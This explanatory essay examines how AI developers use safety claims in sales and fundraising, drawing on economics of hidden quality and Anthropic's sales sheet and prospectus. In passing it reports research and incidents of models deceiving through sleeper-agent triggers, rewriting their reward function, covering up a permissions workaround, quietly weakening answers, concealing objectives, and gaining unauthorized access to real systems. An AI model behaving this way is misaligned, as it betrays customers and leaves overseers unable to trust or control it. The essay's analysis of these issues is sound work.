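# AI Safety as a Selling Point: How Safety Claims Work in Fundraising and Procurement

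## Why buyers and investors cannot easily check a safety claim

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. The companies that build these systems do much of this work themselves, and when they sell the systems or raise money for new ones, they often present it as a reason to choose them over a rival. A large developer may publish test results and a policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for, while a small vendor may show a certificate on its website. This practice is called safety branding, which means presenting a company or its products as safer than others to win customers, investors, staff or political goodwill.

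A safety claim may be true, but buyers and investors usually cannot tell whether it is, and trying harder to check helps only a little. Some of the reasons are specific to AI. Others are much older, and economists explained them in the early 1970s with the examples of used cars, repair shops and job applicants.

### What each audience wants

Investors want returns, and they want the company to have limited exposure to lawsuits, fines and uninsured damage. They can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so harm to outsiders affects them financially only when it becomes a cost to the company. The prospectus, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, also focuses on risks to investors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human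 extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the other risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. That description is fair, but securities law requires a company to disclose risks to the investment and leaves risks to the public to other laws.

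Companies that buy AI products want fewer incidents, permission from their regulators to go ahead, and evidence to cite if a deployment goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts and regulators have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying AI, so a firm may make a defensible decision today and still be found negligent later. Insurance does not fully cover this risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found large gaps in standard policies and a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The count starts the year before ChatGPT came out, so the base must have been small.

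Governments want control over the system and assurance that its use stays within the law, which can put them at odds with other customers. For example, an army may object to a developer's limits on what its model will do, even if the same limits reassure a hospital.

"Safe" means different things to different buyers and investors. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A developer can manage one of these risks well and another badly, so a seller who claims safety in general leaves each listener to assume the claim covers the risk they care about.

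Buyers and investors both depend on information that the developer holds. Published test results rarely come with the exact conditions of the test, so a reader cannot tell whether the results would hold elsewhere or whether the developer softened or withheld bad ones. When developers admit outside testers, they usually do so under private contracts and have a large say over timing, scope and publication. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Developers also use some systems only internally, where customers cannot test them. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the industry needs independent audits with deep access to company records. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their account of what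 outsiders cannot see does not depend on it.

### Two meanings of "auditable"

A vendor can answer these worries by calling its product auditable, but the word has two meanings. System auditability means a customer can use logs, records and version histories to reconstruct what an AI system did. Developer auditability means an outsider can check the developer's safety practices and statements.

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website, built on a large developer's model, and makes it about as auditable as such a system can be. The bank stores every conversation, together with the model version, the bank's instructions to the model and the documents the chatbot looked up. When a customer complains that the chatbot promised she could repay her loan early without a fee, staff check the record and find that it did, because someone had left an old fee sheet in the folder the chatbot searches.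 They remove the sheet and refund the customer.

Suppose the developer also says that it tested the model against attempts to trick it into revealing account data, and that the model resisted them. The bank's logs contain no evidence about that claim, and the bank cannot see how many attacks the developer tried, whether it ran them on the version the bank is using, or whether it left out a worse result.

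In the reverse case, the developer opens its records to independent auditors, who interview staff, repeat the tests and confirm the statement. But the bank bought the chatbot through a reseller that keeps no transcripts and changes the model version without notice. When the customer complains, nobody can find out what the chatbot told her. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can also make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

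The bank needs checks on both the underlying model and its own use of it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if auditors have also examined the model, and that examining the model does not replace checks on the particular use. US bank supervisors have so far left banks to work out how to do this. In April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and its counterparts. The new guidance does not cover the bank's chatbot. As American Banker pointed out, the agencies declared generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "not within the scope of this guidance" because both are new and changing fast.

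### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example is used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so both sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars still on sale then falls, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

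Akerlof built a small model of a car market in which trade stops completely because only the owners know each car's quality. Quality, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality of those is *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. This is always less than the price, so no one trades at any price. At a price of 1, for example, buyers would get cars worth 0.75 to them on average. If the price falls to 0.75, the better cars leave the market and the average one is worth about 0.56. If both sides could see the quality, all the cars would change hands (given buyers with enough money), at an average gain of half a unit per car. Trade also survives if both sides are equally ignorant.

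Nothing like this collapse has happened in AI, nor should one expect it, because buyers can see a good deal of what they pay for, such as whether the code runs. Developers are also partly ignorant of their own products, so the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap between a car's owner and a stranger. But a narrower version of the problem remains, since a developer that spends more on the part of quality that buyers cannot see has trouble earning the money back. Brundage and colleagues make this argument when they call frontier AI markets "prone to adverse selection". They reason that a careful developer pays for its safety work while a less careful one can make similar claims for less, but they do not measure how large the effect is.

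*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave in such a market. Participants completed ten rounds of tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round they could decide alone or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Others saw each system's accuracy but not a second component of its quality, a score for how well it would generalise. They avoided most of the lemons, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the lemons in the pool. Even with full information, when lemons were common, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and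 lost around 20% compared with delegating them all.

Partial labels helped a lot in this study, but participants could trust them because the researchers supplied them. In a real market the seller often supplies the label. Economic theory predicts that sellers will disclose voluntarily if publishing is free and buyers can verify what they read. The best seller publishes its results, buyers grow suspicious of everyone who stays silent, the next-best seller publishes to escape suspicion, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing the literature, found that sellers in practice disclose selectively, bury bad news or make the product too complicated to compare. Posted hygiene grades did improve restaurants, but someone other than the restaurant assigns those grades.

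Akerlof argued that dishonesty harms the buyers who are cheated and also drives out honest business, because buyers stop believing anyone. Environmental advertising had this problem before AI did, and the AI field borrowed its vocabulary. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, from the US environmental group NRDC, Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay after visiting a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money on laundry. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the resulting mistrust has harmed the whole market for green products. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed "safetywashing" for misleadingly presenting a project as helping with alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developer and users intend. A commenter there recalled hearing the term among AI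 ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may have popularized the word rather than invented it. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, independently drew the same comparison and widened the definition to cover misleading people into thinking that safety is a big priority for a company. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

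One reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected to the analogy with greenwashing. The reader argued that outsiders can examine a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The reader also feared that the term would be used to attack people who favour different methods. Vaintrob accepted the worry but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is so well known either. The objection still exposes a gap in the used-car model, which assumes that the seller knows the quality of the product.

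### When use does not reveal quality

The owner of a used car finds out within months whether it is a lemon. Economists call such products experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast wine, an experience good, with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the category of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after use.

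*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) illustrates the problem with car repair. A driver can tell whether the car runs after a repair but not whether it needed everything the mechanic did. The problem arises when the customer lacks the seller's expertise and the same seller both diagnoses the fault and sells the remedy, because doing the two together is cheaper. Darby and Karni had argued almost fifty years earlier that competing sellers will then tend to prescribe more than the customer needs. Later field studies are consistent with this. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did, and taxi drivers in Athens took longer detours with passengers who knew less about the route.

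An AI developer decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests, interprets the results and sells the product. Unlike a car mechanic, who profits from unnecessary repairs, the developer profits by doing too little, because safety work takes time and money and the customer does not notice when it is missing. A driver at least knows after a repair that the car starts, whereas a year without an AI disaster could mean that the developer was careful or that it was lucky.

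Some kinds of safety are not credence goods in this strict sense. A bank will soon find out if its chatbot insults customers or misquotes fees. It is much less likely to discover that the model behaves differently when unmonitored, or that a determined attacker could have taken customer data but never tried. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues learned how good a system was after using it, so they could judge quality more easily than buyers in the AI market can judge safety.

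The distinction matters for the remedies Akerlof proposed, which were guarantees, licensing and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but only for failures that the buyer can detect and the seller can afford. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time, but only if they discover the failure. Chiu and Karni prove that no equilibrium in their model is free of fraud, but they set reputation aside by assuming that customers do not care which supplier they visit. The leading AI developers are few and famous, and they will want to sell again next year. Reputation probably does discipline them for visible failures, but it has much less effect on hidden ones.

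### Signals and their price

A buyer who cannot inspect quality can still observe what sellers are willing to invest in. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who must hire before they know how productive an applicant is. Employers can observe indices, which are traits applicants cannot choose, such as age, and signals, which applicants can acquire with money or effort, such as education. Employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if the more productive ones need less money or effort to acquire it. If all applicants need the same amount, those facing the same wage offer make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing.

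Spence's example has two groups of workers, one with productivity 1 and the other with productivity 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers won't get that much education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and stronger workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Only the more productive workers then reach *y*\*, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

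Put firms in place of workers and the condition for a useful safety signal is:

*cost to a careful firm < reward < cost to a careless firm*

The reward is what a firm gains when others believe it is careful, such as extra contracts or cheaper capital. A statement of principles fails the test because any firm can write one for almost nothing. Opening internal records to outside auditors is more likely to pass. A careful firm pays fees and loses some staff time, while a careless one must also do the safety work it skipped or let the auditors discover that it is missing.

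Expense alone is little evidence that a firm is careful. A large gift to safety research costs a careless firm as much as a careful one, so it mostly shows that the donor is rich. The size of the reward also matters. Suppose a signal costs careful firms 0.75 and careless firms 1.5. If the reward is 1, only careful firms gain by sending it. If customers come to value the signal so much that the reward rises to 2, careless firms will send it too, and it will no longer distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

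A signal can also be informative but wasteful. In Spence's example, education does not make anyone more productive, and raising *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the stronger workers more without telling the employer anything new. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With *y*\* at 1.5, the stronger workers net 1.25 and the weaker ones get 1, so both groups are worse off. Some safety signals will be less wasteful because the work behind them also prevents harm, but a buyer should not assume this of any particular signal.

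In an invented example, a buyer thinks that 40 of 100 vendors are careful. If 90% of the careful vendors and 80% of the careless ones can pass a certification, 36 careful and 48 careless vendors will hold the certificate. The chance that a given holder is careful is then about 43%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing. If only 10% of careless vendors can pass, there are 36 careful holders and 6 careless ones, and the chance rises to about 86%. The same arithmetic applies to a clean record. If a careful vendor has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one 10%, also invented figures, then 99% of careful vendors and 90% of careless ones will have a clean record after one year.

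| What the buyer sees | Careful vendors that show it | Careless vendors that show it | Chance the vendor is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 40% |
| Easy certificate | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Hard certificate | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| One year without an incident | 99% | 90% | 42% |
| Five years without an incident | 95% | 59% | 52% |

Careful vendors pass both certificates at the same rate, so the certificates differ only in how often careless vendors pass. Buyers are least likely to have that figure, because estimating it requires an independent way to identify careless vendors, and a buyer who had one would not need the certificate.

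## How safety research is turned into sales material

Business customers usually first see safety claims in a vendor's own sales material. Some of that material draws on real research, but a study of how models can go wrong does not measure how often the product will. Anthropic once used experiments on deceptive models to support a promise of fewer fines in a single information sheet, which makes the gaps in the reasoning easy to find.

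### From deceptive models to fewer fines

Anthropic's sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* is undated but probably from late 2024, because it presents Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability to operate a computer as new, and Anthropic released that feature in October 2024. The model is long out of date, and the company now describes its processes on web pages called the Transparency Hub. In November 2024 Anthropic (2024) listed its Responsible Scaling Policy first there, and by July 2026 it had added a "Frontier Compliance Framework" beside it. The Hub covers how the company meets its voluntary commitments, so it replaces the sheet's account of process but not its promises to customers.

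The research part of the sheet begins with "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase sets off hidden instructions. Anthropic tells customers that developers can train such models "inadvertently", but in the experiment behind this claim, Hubinger and colleagues trained them deliberately. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that models trained to be deceptive generally stay deceptive even after developers apply safety techniques. Anthropic left out this unfavorable finding about safety training. The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude has any such trigger, or whether Anthropic could find one if it did, which a customer would want to know.

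Anthropic also warns of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in training without doing the task properly. Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. Anthropic infers from such work that a business system might favour short-term gains over long-term objectives, or manipulate reports to hide poor performance. It gives no figure for how often Claude does either. It gives two further warnings, that models can form complex plans and that they can "naturally learn" to deceive, but names no study that a customer could look up.

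All four warnings apply to AI in general, including Anthropic's own models. They are reasons to buy only if a company that finds such problems also fixes them. This is plausible, and a company that never looked for them would surely fix fewer, but the sheet contains no before-and-after results for any of the four.

The sheet's claims about interpretability, the effort to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, are more careful. Anthropic says its study *Towards Monosemanticity* is "paving the way" for more explainable systems, which is fair. In follow-up work that Delaney and colleagues describe, Templeton and colleagues located concepts such as unsafe code and deception inside a medium-sized model, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. They acknowledged that this showed only that the approach might plausibly be useful, and a bank could not use the result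 to explain why its chatbot misquoted a fee.

In Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against a written list of principles, and developers train on those judgments. According to Delaney and colleagues, methods like this are reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from being offensive. Anthropic goes further and claims that the method makes its systems "inherently aligned with human and business values". But offensive replies are a small part of what can go wrong, and businesses do not all share one set of values.

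The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the sheet, Anthropic reassures customers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains at "AI Safety Level 2" and so needs no stronger protection than the company already has. Anthropic both defined the levels and assigned the model to one. The levels also concern catastrophic risks, so a low level is little reassurance to customers who worry that the model will click the wrong button in their accounts.

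The sheet's most checkable claim is that "independent research" suggests Claude resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety controls) better than other leading models. Anthropic links to a public leaderboard as support, but the sheet does not give the scores, the date or the versions compared.

Then comes the promise. Anthropic writes that its "rigorous safety measures and jailbreak" (a word seems to be missing) significantly reduce unintended behaviour, and that this means "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". The support for this consists of three customer stories:

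- GitLab, a software company, said that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" when it compared models for writing code. The linked post is from January 2024, so GitLab was describing an older model than the one on sale.
- A vice-president at nCino, a banking software firm, said that Anthropic's trust and security policy seemed to be ahead of the competition.
- DoorDash, the delivery company, built a customer service system in eight weeks and halved its development time.

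None of the three mentions avoiding a PR crisis, downtime or a fine. The research has little to do with downtime, and a powerful model can have interruptions of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page includes an apology to customers from when Mythos 5, an earlier model, was unavailable, and a later notice that access had returned for some US organizations after export controls were lifted.

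Supporting the promise with evidence would require comparing incident rates. Suppose that 1% of firms using an ordinary model have a PR crisis over it each year, and that a safer model halves this to 0.5% (both figures are invented). By a standard calculation, a researcher would need to follow about 4,700 customers of each model for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Three customers would be too few, but Anthropic might have enough, since the trade publication VentureBeat reported that it had over 300,000 business customers around the end of 2025. Anthropic would also have to show that its customers weren't already more cautious than other firms.

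### Four kinds of claim

The sheet mixes statements that need different kinds of evidence. Sorting them by what would disprove them makes it easier to see what a vendor has committed to.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it to be false | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "We test our models for dangerous abilities" | Records showing that the tests did not take place, or covered a different version | The developer |
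| Product | "Our model resists misuse better than rivals" | A test of the same versions under the same attacks in which a rival does better | Anyone with access to the models |
| Outcome | "You will have fewer incidents" | Incident rates that are no lower than at similar firms using other models | Customers and insurers, who seldom publish it |
| Commitment | "We will stop if a model crosses this line" | A model crosses the line and the developer carries on | Mostly the developer, and only once the case arises |

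A process claim, such as a statement about how a product was tested, can be true even if the product is bad. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it had extensively attacked the filters on its new model, Claude Fable 5, to look for weaknesses. That statement would still have been true if someone had found a way around the filters the next day.

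Product claims are the easiest for outsiders to test, but the numbers mean little without the test conditions. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 over up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported GPT-5's resistance to single attempts. The two measures can give very different results for the same model. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the model resists 98% of single attempts, but the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

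Vendors can also make a product claim hard to test by broadening it. At a conference in Washington, Amodei told business and government buyers that Anthropic could make its models "safe, secure, reliable, lower hallucinations", according to CIO Dive. Customers can count hallucinations, which are confident false statements, but a low count is not evidence that the model would behave well when unmonitored.

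Claims about outcomes appeal most to buyers but have the weakest support. Commitments are hard to judge because nobody can test a promise to stop until the time comes to stop. Before then, the developer can also change the conditions for stopping, which makes the promise meaningless without breaking it. Promises with a date are easier to judge. In February 2019, OpenAI promised that within six months it would again discuss its policy on releasing a model. MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had published a paper on the results so far.

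### Logs, retention and long documents

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sell business versions of their AI products with audit logs, interfaces that send records to a customer's compliance software, and settings for how long the vendor keeps data. Vendors often say these features make AI auditable. They do help a customer reconstruct what a system did, but how much they help depends on details that the word "auditable" leaves out. A log that records who used the system and when, but not the text of the exchange, would not have settled the dispute over the bank's early-repayment fee. A compliance interface helps if someone connects it before the complaint arrives. Short retention protects privacy but makes reconstruction harder, so a customer that asks its vendor to delete everything needs to keep its own copy.

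Fable 5 shows how a complete log can still mislead. Hours after the release, researchers and developers objected to a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would quietly weaken its answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development. A customer's log would contain the weakened answer but no sign that it had been weakened. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic said it would instead block risky responses and usually have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer. It said at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable 5 alone. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 sessions a day could have up to 500 that include another model's work, so a useful log has to record which model produced each answer.

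None of these features lets a buyer check the developer's own statements. Vendors offer documents for that purpose. VentureBeat advises buyers that Anthropic's 153-page card for Opus 4.5 "enables procurement conversations that a 60-page card cannot", referring to OpenAI's card for GPT-5. Length is a poor measure, but the documents can disclose more than the sales material. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic describes the model covering up a permissions workaround and its access to an answer it was supposed to work out. Those sections give a buyer more information than a general statement that AI models may deceive.

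VentureBeat also argues that Anthropic's written principles let businesses audit what guides the model. The principles record what the developer intended, but the buyer needs to know whether the model follows them.

### The research that companies have reason to do

A company's choice of research topics partly determines what it can advertise. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. They then considered how much each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

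Work on human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, made up 39% of the papers. It has the strongest commercial case because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Interpretability made up 24%, robustness (keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs) 13%, and safety evaluations 11%. Only one paper was on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. The search found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and none on controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

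These counts are a rough guide to effort. Companies keep some research private, especially on defences that an attacker could study, and the method used to select papers missed relevant DeepMind work on interacting systems. The figures are also more than two years old, though the reasoning about incentives is less dated. Delaney and colleagues pointed out, for example, that companies benefit from safety evaluations they can cite to show that a product is safe, so they have a motive to make those evaluations easy to pass. Hiring outside evaluators does not remove the problem, because a company may prefer those who write easier tests.

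The sheet contradicts one of Delaney and colleagues' predictions. They expected model organisms to bring little reputational benefit, because publicity about deliberately dangerous models could alarm people. They also suggested that a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if it demonstrably knows how its products might be unsafe. Yet Anthropic listed sleeper agents first among its research findings. It also advertised interpretability to customers, although Delaney and colleagues had thought that this work would impress job candidates more. Neither choice proves that customers cared, but Anthropic evidently thought that research on dangers would help it sell to businesses. A company that expects this has a commercial reason to do such research that Delaney and colleagues did not count.

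### Warnings as advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, critics have accused AI companies of exploiting this. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. The post also included a table of record-breaking test scores and a notice that the company was hiring. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later helped found Anthropic.

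When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many academics in the field thought it was after "media hype", according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Howard, a language-model researcher himself, was undecided. He estimated that another organization could reproduce the model for about $100,000 and would probably need at least a couple of months, which gave everyone else some time to prepare. But the groups most likely to run a large disinformation campaign could afford that sum, while small organizations that might help defend against one could not. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

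OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months, by which time others had released bigger models. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey it also reported, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last stage added little risk. This record is equally consistent with an exaggerated warning and a sensible delay. OpenAI had said at the outset that it was not sure the decision was right, an admission that would be unusual in an advertisement.

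By 2025 the complaint had spread to economic warnings. CNN (2025) wrote that Amodei's predictions about jobs "feel more like an ad than a PSA" (a public service announcement) and asked Anthropic to show its evidence. An article in Disaster Recovery Journal said such talk was aimed at security chiefs, compliance teams, and the policymakers and journalists who spread the message.

The largest case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be made generally available. Selected organizations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems first. On 9 June, just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model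 for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus connected the episode to GPT-2. His *The revenge of Claude Mythos* called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and observed that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning.

The warning had substance, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had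 no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, judged the risk credible and the delay reasonable. A true warning can still be good publicity, especially when a government test confirms it.

Anthropic attributed the release to improved safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management there, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This fits the company's April announcement, which Willison quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* and which gave the safe release of Mythos-class models "at scale" as the eventual goal, once better safeguards existed. The public version also blocks some of what made the original alarming, and Anthropic still limits the less restricted Mythos models to vetted users. So the "release"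 in Marcus's pattern was less of a reversal than he suggests, although nine weeks is a short time to solve a problem of that size.

Amodei has addressed a related complaint, that warnings like his turn the public against AI. In an August 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), he instead blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments going back decades. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported the same remarks. They do not answer the charge that the warnings are advertising, because warnings that put the public off may still work on buyers. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) makes roughly this argument. Airlines stopped using the word "safe" in their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes, she writes, whereas business buyers and investors took Anthropic's talk of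 catastrophe as a sign of diligence. When Anthropic tried a television advertisement showing a burning house and rows of tombstones, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it was satire.

By the logic of Spence's signals, whether withholding Mythos was evidence of care depends on how much it cost Anthropic. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that it cost a great deal, because the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* replied that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and had not considered that the model might not have been ready for release. Anthropic also kept some of the income. It priced Mythos Preview for its partners at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, two and a half times what it later charged the public for Fable 5, although it also committed $100 million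 in free credits. If Anthropic had the computing capacity to serve everyone in April, it gave up nine weeks of wider sales. If it did not, the restriction cost it very little, and a careless company could have made the same announcement.

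## What developers tell investors about safety

Anthropic raised money on its safety mission before it had a product. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led a $124 million round in May 2021, months after its founders left OpenAI. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a donor to AI risk research, led a $580 million round in April 2022. Anthropic said the money would go towards AI systems that people can steer and interpret. Tallinn has said he invests in AI companies partly to displace investors who care less about safety.

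That reasoning works only while investors like Tallinn supply much of the money. Anthropic's last private round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026). Tallinn's entire 2021 round was 0.2% as large. By then Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue, according to *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for the research firm PitchBook. Both companies sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they had good reasons to invest regardless of what they thought of its safety work.

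Safe Superintelligence raised billions on a safety mission without having a product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said their first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that they would sell nothing before then. They presented this as a safety measure because it would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation that Reuters put at $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In June 2026, Rolfes still listed it at $32 billion, with no revenue.

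Having no customers removes one reason to hurry, but it also leaves outsiders with no model to test and no incident record to examine, so investors had to rely on the founders' word and their record as researchers. That record alone may have been enough to raise the money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion in July 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product yet and did not make safety its whole purpose. Her company's valuation was lower, at $12 billion, but the two start-ups differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap, if any, was due to safety.

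### A prospectus that sells safety and warns about it

Unlike private investors, who can question the founders, most members of the public have only the prospectus. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

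Anthropic begins its pitch to investors on the cover of its prospectus, where it describes its corporate form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A standard notice on the cover states that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A safety claim in a prospectus therefore has no more official backing than one in an advertisement, although a false one exposes the company to more legal risk.

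In its risk factors, Anthropic tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, and that it could lose customers if they stopped seeing it as safety-focused. The company is describing its safety reputation as a commercial asset. That reputation depends on what customers believe, so it could be damaged by unfair publicity as well as by a real failure, or could survive even if the models became less safe. Anthropic does not estimate how much of its revenue depends on this reputation.

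The same reputation can also cost money while it lasts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already an example, and Nolan reports that it could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

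Warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count, and Chakravorti puts them at 69,800 of 240,000 words. Much of this is the usual material about competition and regulation. The passages on safety range from very general statements to specific facts, so an investor can learn much more from some than from others.

In one of the more specific disclosures, Anthropic said that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) carries a headline, probably about the same incidents, saying that the models hacked three organizations on their own. An investor can ask which safeguards failed, whether the owners of the systems suffered losses, and what Anthropic has changed since.

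Anthropic also admits that its safeguards may not keep up with its models. According to ABC News, it calls them "incomplete" and possibly outdated, and says people have got round them before and may do so again. It adds that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The sales sheet, by contrast, promised fewer crises and fines, although it concerned older models.

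Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The second admission is the most important for a company that sells safety, because such a decline would also make the test results it shows to customers less reliable. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, and the company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

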